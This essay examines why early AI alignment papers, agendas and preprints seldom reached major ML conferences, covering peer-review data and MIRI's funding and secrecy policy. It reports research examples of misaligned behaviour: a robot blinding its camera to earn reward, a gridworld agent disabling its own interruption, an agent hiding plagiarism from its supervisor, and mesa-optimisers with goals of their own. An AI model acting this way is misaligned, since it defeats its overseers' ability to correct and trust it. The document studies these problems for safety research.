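"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is a research agenda. It describes problems and suggests ways to work on them, but doesn't solve any. Its running example is an office cleaning robot that could go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because the shortest route goes through it.
- It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
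- Its owner can't check every decision, and it never learns to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper.
- It tries out new ways of mopping and puts the wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous in a factory.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote MIRI's own machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the same year. They listed eight topics and described "Concrete Problems" as the more concrete of the two agendas. They wanted to spend less time on areas with existing research and more on new ones.

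Taylor and colleagues discussed how a system can detect that its training examples are ambiguous. They retold an old story about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would detect that it had no examples of Soviet tanks under clouds and query a person. Active learning offers a partial solution. The system keeps every rule that fits its examples, finds a picture that the rules classify differently, such as an American tank in sunshine, and requests a label from a person. But the guarantees in that field usually assume that later pictures resemble the training pictures, which might not hold if the Soviets started disguising their tanks.

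A research agenda is useful, but it doesn't look much like a conference paper. Taylor and colleagues took about fifteen pages to cover their topics, nearly twice the NeurIPS limit. Reviewers also have little to check in an agenda, since its claims are mostly that certain questions are worth asking.

Length alone did not rule out every venue. IJCAI accepted the survey by Everitt and colleagues in its survey track, and the preprint of that survey is more than 20 pages long. The track might not have suited "Concrete Problems", however, because that paper is an agenda for future research rather than a survey of existing work.

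### Supervising a system that knows more than you

Three preprints from 2018 deal with the main weakness of learning from human feedback, which is that people can reward only what they recognise as good. In a talk on recent progress in alignment, Shah illustrated this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that no human would have made and that turned out to be crucial. It could find the move because it had learned from winning and losing. If people had scored each move, they would probably have marked this one down.

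Shah described a possible way around this. Suppose a person had a thousand years to think about a decision, and a machine could learn to give the same answer in a few minutes. The machine would still be following human judgement, but with far better results than any human could get in the same few minutes. The three preprints proposed ways to approximate this without waiting a thousand years.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts", from OpenAI, describes a training method that starts with a person who can answer only easy questions. When she gets a hard one, she splits it into parts, gives the parts to copies of the current system, and combines their answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round the copies are better, so she can handle harder questions. If she always splits a question in two and the system imitates perfectly, ten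 rounds produce a system that does the work of about a thousand people (2¹⁰ = 1,024), each doing a small part. The experiments used small computing problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, with a simple program in place of the person.

"AI safety via debate", also from OpenAI, proposes that two copies of a system argue for different answers and a person decides who won. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The supporting argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited time can settle problems in a class called NP by checking a written proof. By watching two perfect debaters, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger, because the debaters have to defend only the steps that their opponent attacks. In the experiment, a program had to identify a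 handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", mostly by DeepMind researchers, is a research agenda with no new experiments. It proposes training assistants to help people judge a more difficult task. To judge a novel, for example, a person might use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar. People would train these assistants the same way as the agents in the 2017 preference paper, and could then use them to train better assistants.

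All three proposals are about people supervising very capable systems, which did not exist in 2018. In Shah's example of the difficulty, an agent that has to write a new novel secretly copies passages from five library books, and the supervisor would have to search the whole library to catch it. No system of the time could write a readable novel or hide plagiarism in one, so researchers had to experiment with digits and shortest routes. A reviewer could fairly have objected that these experiments gave little evidence about the main claim.

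Conferences became interested in debate once researchers could run the experiments. In 2024, ICML gave a best-paper award to "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers", in which language models debated questions about stories that the judge had not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate. The 2018 preprint, "AI safety via debate", may simply have come too early for such experiments.

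### A benchmark without a winner, and an argument without an experiment

"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017), from DeepMind, included experiments in eight tiny worlds, each with a reward that the agent can see and a hidden score that also accounts for safety. In one, the agent has to cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped, but it can first detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward but lowers the hidden score. Two leading algorithms could not solve the eight problems satisfactorily.

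AI Safety Gridworlds was a benchmark, which should have appealed to reviewers more than an agenda did. But it consisted entirely of toy environments and came without a new algorithm that did well on them. NeurIPS had no separate track for datasets and benchmarks until 2021, and it is unclear whether DeepMind submitted the paper to the main track before then.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) made a striking argument but had nothing to measure. Shah explained the argument with the example of searching through computer programs for one that plays noughts and crosses well. The search first finds programs with simple habits, such as starting in the centre. Eventually it finds a program that does its own searching, looking ahead through the possible moves and picking the best.

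Training a neural network is also a search through the network's possible settings. It might produce what the preprint calls a mesa-optimiser, a network that pursues an objective of its own. That objective has to fit the training tasks, but it could differ from the intended one everywhere else. In Shah's example, a program that learned noughts and crosses and then plays Connect Four might keep trying to get three in a row and lose badly. The consequences could be much worse with a powerful system, even if the designers had written a perfect reward function.

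In 2019 nobody could point to a trained network that clearly did this. Three years later ICML accepted "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This doesn't show that the agent was searching for anything internally, which is much harder to establish. But the researchers had turned part of the argument into an experiment that could pass peer review.

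### Writing for colleagues

Forums suited some of this work better than any conference did. "Risks from Learned Optimization" appeared there in instalments, as well as on arXiv. MIRI had announced a forthcoming paper called "The Inner Alignment Problem" by the same five people, which was evidently the same work under an earlier title.

"Embedded Agency" (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, began as a series of posts illustrated with hand-drawn cartoons. It concerns an easily overlooked simplification in reinforcement learning theory, which usually treats the agent as separate from its environment, like somebody playing a video game. The game can't damage the player, and the player can in principle hold a complete model of the game. A real robot is part of the world, so it has to reason about itself, and it is too small to hold a complete model of the world. It may also change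 its own parts, or contain parts that work against each other.

Demski and Garrabrant mainly explained why these difficulties belong together and why existing theory doesn't solve them. They had no single new theorem to present, and a reader who knew MIRI's papers would have found few new results. They were writing for people who might want to work on the problems, and cartoons probably suit those readers better than an eight-page, two-column paper.

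Blog posts could also serve as references. When Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, asked its advisers about a problem MIRI was studying, one answered partly by linking to a post by Paul Christiano. Shah sent listeners to a forum series on embedded agency and to a set of blog posts on how a supervisor could know everything that an agent knows. The field was so small that researchers could reach most of the people who cared without a conference.

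### Betting on mathematics

"Logical Induction" (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, was the most technical of the eight. It presented an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The statements include mathematical conjectures, the results of long computations, and claims about the algorithm's own probabilities.

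Ordinary probability theory handles such statements badly. A particular digit of π either is 5 or isn't, and anyone with enough time could work it out, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1. But someone who hasn't done the calculation should assign a probability of about 10%. An agent that reasons about other programs, or about its own future behaviour, constantly faces questions like this.

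Two earlier MIRI preprints had each solved part of the problem. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), explains in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that "Inductive Coherence" gave a method that respects logical relations between statements, for example that two mutually exclusive claims can't both be 60% likely. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a method that respects patterns, for example that 5 is as common as any other digit. The simplest methods for these two tasks turned out to be incompatible.

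Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The logical induction criterion is, roughly, that no trader who runs a reasonably fast program and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

Suppose the market charges 60 cents for a statement and 60 cents for its opposite. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, whichever is true. If the prices stayed that way, the trader could repeat the sale forever. Now suppose the market charges 30 cents for each of a thousand claims that some distant digit of π is 5. Selling one share of each brings in $300, and the trader pays out about $100. Preventing unlimited profits eventually requires correcting both kinds of pricing error, so one criterion covers logical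 relations and patterns.

"Logical Induction" is more than a hundred pages long in full. A short version passed peer review and appeared in 2017 at TARK, a small conference on reasoning about rationality and knowledge, which is not one of the four conferences. In 2016 MIRI said that it was submitting the result to journals, but it still describes the long version as a preprint on its page for the paper.

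### Twelve reviewers and a grant

Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment is the closest thing to a public record of how experts judged MIRI's unpublished work. The foundation was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It found MIRI unusually hard to evaluate because the research didn't belong to any one academic field, so it organised its own peer review of five recent results.

The foundation recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student, and used four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. All four advisers had co-written "Concrete Problems", so they had their own views about which research was useful. Two of the advisers read each of the four written papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's programme on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Only Dewey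 and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential.

Before the reviews, Soares estimated how the outside academics would respond. They were reading the two preprints on logical uncertainty, an unfinished draft called "Optimal Predictors", and "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", which is about software for checking proofs.

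| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | Open Philanthropy's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

Soares was right about the general reception but underestimated the last paper. It was also the only one of the four that had already appeared at a conference, a 2015 meeting on theorem proving. Soares recalled that the paper left out the AI motivation entirely, and reviewers in an established field could apparently admire MIRI's work without knowing its purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said almost as little about their motivation in their first NeurIPS paper.

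Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could fund. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built very powerful AI with deep learning within 20 years.

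Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. The foundation thought its assessment might be wrong, valued having unusually pessimistic people in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail long before most others did. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

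The sample was somewhat unfair to MIRI because the foundation had asked for work by newer staff and left out the paper on the grain of truth problem, which UAI accepted that year. MIRI said this was the only paper on its list written with publication in mind. Soares had given it at least a 40% chance of being well received, far higher than any of the others. But an organisation with a budget of nearly $2 million a year should probably be able to impress a reviewer with more than one paper.

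### What the reviews caught and missed

Soares published a reply to the anonymous reviews and quoted them at length. The reviews show what MIRI might have gained or lost by submitting more of its work to conferences.

One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof of "Asymptotic Convergence". For example, the proof applied a rule that holds only for fixed quantities to a random one. The reviewer suspected that MIRI could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares admitted that it was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, posted clarifications. Ordinary peer review would also have found these gaps, which discussion on a friendly forum had not.

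The same reviewer asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper has a section on an example where this method fails. In the example, one toss of a fair coin determines a long run of answers. If it lands heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" gets the entire run right, and the method gives that forecaster more weight than one who correctly says 50%. The reviewer had missed this, perhaps because of the unfamiliar notation, which Soares conceded was stranger than it needed to be.

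Other objections were about purpose. A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" pointed out that its algorithm would take exponentially long to run. Soares answered that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that the existing theories of ideal reasoning couldn't run on any computer, so even a very slow algorithm was progress. Another reviewer called the authors smart but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities", and found the problems they worked on unexciting. This reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area, and admitted to not having read MIRI's other papers carefully.

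Soares had predicted such reactions. He expected most reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" to find the mathematics correct but perhaps easy, and to wonder what problem it solved. He based this on similar reactions in some earlier reviews from IJCAI. MIRI had evidently submitted at least one paper there, and IJCAI probably rejected it, since the register lists no MIRI papers from that conference.

### Was formal review worth the effort?

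Yudkowsky offered an explanation for the poor reception in comments that Soares attached to his reply. He thought that most progress in AI safety consisted of clearer concepts, and that the most useful techniques would have very simple cores. He expected a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem to read three paragraphs and think "Oh I could have thought of that." He regarded difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. If he was right, reviewers who look for difficult mathematics will reward the wrong papers.

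Soares made a related complaint in 2018. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report that they had become slightly less confused about something. The new understanding usually sounds obvious once somebody states it. He also apologised that the papers he had written for academic publication did a bad job of explaining what had originally confused him.

Both men had a point, but accepted papers suggest that they were too pessimistic. IJCAI accepted "The Off-Switch Game", whose main idea fits in a small table, and NeurIPS accepted the first Berkeley paper, whose theorems were easy. The Occam paper, also accepted, is largely a report that a seemingly sensible idea doesn't work. The Berkeley researchers also had simple ideas, but they used terms specialists already knew and gave an example that an outsider could follow. Reviewers of MIRI's papers kept asking for such examples, and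 Soares agreed that the lack of them was a weakness of "Inductive Coherence".

MIRI's public position in 2016 was more moderate. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about its publication record, MIRI replied that it definitely planned to publish more at places like UAI and that good relations with academics were valuable. But it saw no point in being an independent nonprofit if it then put itself under academia's pressure to publish. It thought work like "Optimal Predictors" was useful for research but not very useful for winning over academics.

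The commenter was unconvinced, arguing that if experts could appreciate MIRI's work only after long conversations with MIRI, they might just be right that it wasn't very good. The commenter lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable.

### Research kept private

In November 2018 MIRI largely stopped trying to publish. Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of MIRI's results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would have a specific safety benefit.

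One reason was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought that MIRI's work might turn out to be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory, and that it could take years to find out which. Interval arithmetic returns an upper and a lower limit instead of a single number. It makes errors visible and doesn't speed anything up, so publishing a discovery like that is harmless. Probability theory was central to the discovery of programs that can recognise a cat in a photograph, even though it can't do that by itself.

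Some researchers reported that this worry had also made them shy away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. The new policy let them explore an idea before deciding whether to release it.

Writing for outsiders also takes time, and Soares believed that MIRI was in a hurry. He had solved one of the problems on its first agenda but was spending little time writing papers, so he could promise the result only "soon. Or, at least, eventually." He also doubted that anybody would miss the papers. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's work often misunderstood why MIRI had done it.

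Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and would be less able to help researchers elsewhere. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. The loss of criticism seems the most serious, since an outside reader had found flaws in one of MIRI's main proofs only two years earlier. Donors also had a problem, because they could not easily tell an organisation with important secrets from one with nothing to show.

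Because of the policy, counts of published papers leave out an unknown amount of research from late 2018 onwards by MIRI, one of the oldest alignment groups. The policy doesn't explain why any of the eight works missed a conference, because all eight were released.

### Did it matter?

Within the field, these works seem to have lost very little influence by not appearing at a conference. In his talk, Shah discussed the cooperative game from NeurIPS 2016 and mentioned a theorem that appears to be the one by Mindermann and Armstrong. But most of the ideas he recommended, including embedded agency, amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling and mesa-optimisation, came from preprints and forum posts. His audience already cared about alignment, so the talk doesn't show how much influence these works had outside the field.

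"Concrete Problems" also reached people outside the field. Other papers have cited it thousands of times, which probably puts it ahead of every accepted paper in the register except the 2017 preference paper. Citation counts somewhat overstate the influence of research agendas, because researchers often cite one in their introduction to explain why a problem matters, whether or not they use anything in it. It also helped that the authors worked at Google, OpenAI and two famous universities. An unknown doctoral student would have found it much harder to get a preprint noticed without a conference's approval.

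MIRI's more mathematical work had less influence on machine learning, as Soares acknowledged, but publishing it at a top conference might not have changed that. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" appeared at UAI, but agent foundations remained a tiny subject at the big conferences.

Funders didn't insist on a conference paper either. Open Philanthropy announced a further $3.75 million for MIRI over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017*. One main reason was that it had by then made more grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. The other was a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. That review did more for MIRI's budget than its two UAI papers had. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical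 on balance, but the foundation now had a better case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable.

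## Did reviewing hold safety work back?

A common complaint about these years is that safety work stayed out of conferences because it had too few of the theorems, benchmarks and top scores they wanted. If so, reviewers probably asked for the same things in the alignment papers that did get in. NeurIPS posted 22 reviews of the seven papers described earlier, few enough to check by hand for such requests.

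### Counting the requests

The table counts how many reviewers made each kind of criticism or request. One review can appear in several columns.

- **Evidence:** the reviewer wanted new experiments, comparisons or data.
- **Realism:** the reviewer doubted that the setting or the assumptions matched real use.
- **Theory:** the reviewer found the theory shallow, or a proof or derivation wrong, unclear or poorly supported.
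- **Novelty:** the reviewer thought some or all of the work too close to what already existed.
- **Clarity:** the reviewer wanted better writing, notation, definitions or examples.

| Paper | Reviews | Evidence | Realism | Theory | Novelty | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| El Mhamdi and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
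| *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Mindermann and Armstrong | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Christiano and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 15 |

Fifteen of the 22 reviewers asked for clearer papers, although a few of them only listed typos or an undefined symbol.

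Exactly one reviewer of each of the five papers without large-scale experiments asked for new evidence, so the request was common but never came from a majority of a paper's reviewers. A sixth reviewer asked for two more comparisons in the 2018 Atari paper, which was already based on hundreds of training runs.

Only two of the seven reviewers who complained about theory thought it was too easy, and both were reviewing the first Berkeley paper. The others mainly wanted the existing mathematics to be correct. One thought a line in El Mhamdi and colleagues' appendix had dropped a condition the proof needed. A reviewer of *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* asked about mistakes in situations the agent hardly ever reaches. Such a mistake lowers the average reward only slightly, so the policy as a whole might not be bad enough for the theorem to apply.

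No reviewer asked for a state-of-the-art score. The harshest reviewer of the first Berkeley paper came closest, crediting it for explaining how it related to the state of the art. No reviewer objected to the subject either. Three called the problem important, and one described reward design as "a highly relevant topic for the NIPS audience". Two used the term "value alignment" while praising the paper.

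Half of the complaints about novelty were about the 2017 preference paper, which had the most conventional experiments of the five papers from 2016 and 2017. Using standard tasks made the work easy to judge, but also easy to compare with earlier systems. Two reviewers of the 2018 follow-up, however, described it as a combination of existing methods and didn't seem to mind.

Some of these decisions are debatable. For example, the table lists a remark about cars from different manufacturers as a doubt about realism, although the reviewer said it wasn't much of a criticism. Classifying a few remarks differently would not change the overall pattern, except perhaps for novelty, where the numbers are smallest.

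A much bigger problem is that NeurIPS accepted all seven papers. Suppose the conference accepted five alignment papers that had drawn a complaint about missing experiments. The public reviews would look the same whether ten papers or a hundred had drawn it, but the complaint would hardly have mattered in the first case and would have nearly ruled out acceptance in the second.

### Two committees, one paper

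Every author at NeurIPS also depended on luck, and the conference has measured how much. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, divided the reviewers into two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. Neither committee saw the other's reviews. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, gave the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

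| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Each accepted only about half of the papers the other chose. If they had chosen at random, the overlap would have been about a quarter, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a lot. The sample of accepted papers was small, so the true overlap could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%.

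Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked for the cause. They divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here yᵢⱼ is the score that reviewer j gives paper i. The first part, fᵢ, is the quality all reviewers see in the paper, bⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and εᵢⱼ is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper, this much subjectivity made two committees disagree about more than a third of the papers that each accepted. Most of the inconsistency can therefore be explained without careless reviewing.

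The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, where random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The conference had grown more than fivefold between the two experiments, but its decisions had not become noticeably more arbitrary. One experiment took place before the 2015 to 2019 period and the other after it, so the figure of about one half probably holds for those years too.

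An alignment researcher with a rejected paper therefore had good reason to try again. A different committee would have accepted about 17.5% of the rejected papers in 2014 and 15% in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at another venue, including 33 at ICML, 14 at IJCAI and 11 at UAI. Another 177 were only on arXiv, and 76 were online without a venue. One rejected paper was eventually cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. Influential preprints that no conference published are unusual, but they exist in other fields besides alignment.

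The choice of papers for talks was even less consistent. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentation, and agreed on only three. *Inverse Reward Design* got a full talk at NeurIPS in 2017, which is evidence that it was well received, but another committee might well have made it a poster.

Reviewers were also poor at predicting influence. The correlation between review scores and later citations was 0.05, effectively zero, for papers accepted in 2014, and 0.22 for rejected papers. Reviewers were apparently somewhat better at recognising weak papers than important ones. By this standard, the two reviewers who were unimpressed by Christiano and colleagues' paper were not unusually bad at predicting influence.

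Luck affects papers on every subject, so it can't explain why one subject is scarce. It may even have helped alignment researchers. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes are better than consistent ones, which could make the conference reject one kind of paper every time. When reviewers differ, a paper that most of them would dislike can still get in if it happens to be assigned to three who like it.

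### Extra equations

Other researchers thought that reviewing had more systematic faults. Zachary Lipton had led the work on intrinsic fear, and Jacob Steinhardt had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In their July 2018 paper on habits across machine learning, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, they wrote that peer review placed a high value on technical novelty, and that authors perhaps responded with needlessly complex models and fancy mathematics.

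Their main example of unnecessary complexity was a series of language models. Researchers had credited the improvements to new designs, but the gains came from better tuning of the training settings. When another group tuned all the models equally well, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, calls the misuse of mathematics "mathiness", a term from the economist Paul Romer. One form is the spurious theorem, which makes a paper look deeper without supporting its main claim. For example, the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, included a theorem about a simpler kind of problem than training networks. The proof later turned out to be wrong, but the method worked well in practice. Lipton recalled an experienced colleague telling him early in his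 doctorate that a paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of this, but thought that equations tended to convince reviewers even when they were hard to follow.

Lipton and Steinhardt criticized their own work too. Steinhardt named one of his own theorems as an example of mathiness. They also objected to technical terms that suggest human qualities, such as "curiosity" and "fear", and Lipton had used "fear" himself.

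Lipton and Steinhardt wrote their essay for a workshop on debates in machine learning and based it on examples and experience. They did not count how often reviewers rewarded unnecessary mathematics, and they called their explanation of the causes speculation. The alignment reviews are mixed evidence that reviewers rewarded it. Reviewers criticised easy theorems and a contrived constant, and one praised El Mhamdi and colleagues for emphasising ideas "rather than rendering a boring sequence of symbols". These reviewers were not easily impressed by equations, but mathematics was the main point of the papers they were reviewing.

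### What highly cited papers valued

In "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure what machine learning researchers care about. They took 100 of the most highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values each expressed. Two people labelled 40% of the papers to check consistency, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes the method.

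Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites an early version of the study. Building on previous work came second. Researchers who had to invent both a problem and a way to measure success would have found it hard to show either value. *Metaethical Perspectives* also describes a feedback loop in which a strong emphasis on performance leads other researchers to pursue it too. It credits this point to Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli, and Milli was also an author of three papers in the register.

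The study is good evidence of what successful papers advertised but weaker evidence of what reviewers demanded. Highly cited papers are not typical, and a method that performs well gets cited partly because other people use it. Birhane and colleagues also had no rejected papers for comparison. A later study of abstracts across computer science, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), still leaves the relationship between values and citations to future work.

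### How many papers were there to reject?

The simplest explanation for the small number of accepted papers is that few people were writing them. NeurIPS accepted about 21% of all submissions over the five years. If it accepted alignment papers at the same rate, the nine in the register imply about 42 submissions, or eight a year. That seems plausible for a field that began the period with a few dozen researchers, some of whom never wrote for conferences. If there were 90 submissions, only 10% were accepted, about half the overall rate. Nobody has published the number of submissions, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

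A shortage of safety papers best explains why so few were accepted in the early years. This explanation is less convincing for 2019, because safety organisations were by then writing dozens of technical papers a year and NeurIPS accepted only one alignment paper. Chance could still have played a large part in that result. If authors had submitted ten papers and each had an independent 21% chance of acceptance, NeurIPS would have accepted one or none about a third of the time.

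Many of these papers were probably never submitted to NeurIPS. Berkeley's record suggests that a group wanting to pass peer review could usually do so at some venue.

Authors may also have kept papers back because they expected a rejection, in which case peer review would have affected papers that reviewers never saw. Soares's low expectations of reviewers and Hadfield-Menell's memory of what could get through peer review in 2015 suggest that this happened. But researchers aren't good at predicting reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the typical NeurIPS author in 2021 put the chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the real rate was about 26%. Alignment researchers may have made the opposite mistake and been too pessimistic. Authors' usual optimism also means that nearly any group of them will feel that it has been rejected more often than it deserved.

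### Poor fit or dislike?

General reviewing standards suited some alignment work badly. The 2014 reviewer instructions, which Cortes and Lawrence reprinted, included the question of whether a submission was a complete piece of work "or merely a position paper". A reviewer who applied this strictly could have rejected "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" even while agreeing with all of it. However, the instructions also included a separate impact score, which let reviewers mark a paper that had a flaw, such as too little evaluation, but could open up a new direction.

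Poor fit with the venues explains which kinds of work are missing better than it explains why there are so few papers. Agendas, long conceptual arguments and proposals for supervising future systems hardly appear in the main tracks, while formal models, theorems and Atari experiments do. ICLR's decisions don't fit this pattern neatly. Theorems and Atari results apparently weren't enough to get the intrinsic fear paper accepted there, but Shah's paper was accepted with toy environments.

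Finding suitable reviewers was part of the difficulty, though a reviewer's unfamiliarity with the area did not always count against a paper. One reviewer of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper admitted to not being an expert in the area but still wanted it published. All four reviewers of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* said they had understood it reasonably well, including the one who thought two of its proofs were unsound or unclear. Finding suitable reviewers has since become harder, and not only for alignment papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and argue that the number of qualified reviewers has grown far more slowly.

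There is less evidence that reviewers disliked the topic itself, mainly researchers' memories of a taboo and one mild complaint about "strong AI" examples. But the reviews also contained friendly remarks, IJCAI accepted "The Off-Switch Game" into its main track, and safety had a visible presence at the conferences. Krakovna's report on NeurIPS 2016 for the Future of Life Institute mentions a symposium and two workshops that covered safety in some form. It also describes how OpenAI used Universe, its new collection of training environments, to demonstrate an agent exploiting a badly designed reward.

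Dislike of safety work would be hard to detect even if it was common, because a hostile reviewer could have written that a paper lacked experiments, and NeurIPS did not post reviews of rejected papers. Still, outright dislike seems the least likely of these explanations for most of the period, since reviewers kept accepting papers whose safety motive was clear from the first page. A shortage of submissions probably explains most of the low numbers, and general reviewing standards explain much of what was missing.

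### Did authors write for the reviewers?

Researchers who knew what reviewers liked could have changed their work to match. Inverse reinforcement learning would have been a sensible choice, because it was an established subject with specialists who could review it. Six of the nine NeurIPS papers in the register are about working out what people want from what they do, say or write down. But the Berkeley group had little need of encouragement from reviewers to work on the subject. Stuart Russell had helped to found it around 2000, long before he had a centre for alignment research, and it addresses a central part of the alignment problem.

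The best example of added proofs is intrinsic fear, which gained two theorems between 2016 and March 2018. Four months later, its co-author Lipton published an essay with Steinhardt that describes the pressure to add mathematics. He doesn't say there that he felt this pressure with intrinsic fear, and the theorems address a reasonable question. There is little sign elsewhere of theorems added for show, and the papers on interruptibility and on Occam's razor would have almost no content without their proofs.

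Authors do seem to have said little about long-term risks, but they were fairly open about alignment. The abstract of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* begins by saying that a system must align its values with people's to be helpful and "pose no unwarranted risks", and it offers a formal definition of "the value alignment problem". The abstract of *Inverse Reward Design* describes a car that learned its reward on clean roads and then drives too fast in snow. Christiano and colleagues began their abstract with the need to communicate complex goals to machines and didn't mention danger.

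All three discuss everyday usefulness or everyday accidents instead of catastrophe. This may have been caution, as Hadfield-Menell's later comments suggest. It may also have been good writing, because a reader can picture a car skidding on snow more easily than a superintelligent machine. The reviewer who complained about "strong AI" examples wanted a more concrete one for much the same reason. Either way, a researcher who read only the conference papers would have had trouble learning why some authors thought the work was urgent.

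### A journal with other rules

Some alignment researchers still think the conferences reward the wrong things. In 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal. Riedel had built the database of safety papers with Angelica Deibel, and MacKinlay is a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency. According to the journal, machine learning conferences have some strong safety content but overemphasise "short-term capabilities at the expense of long-term conceptual understanding", and their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated.

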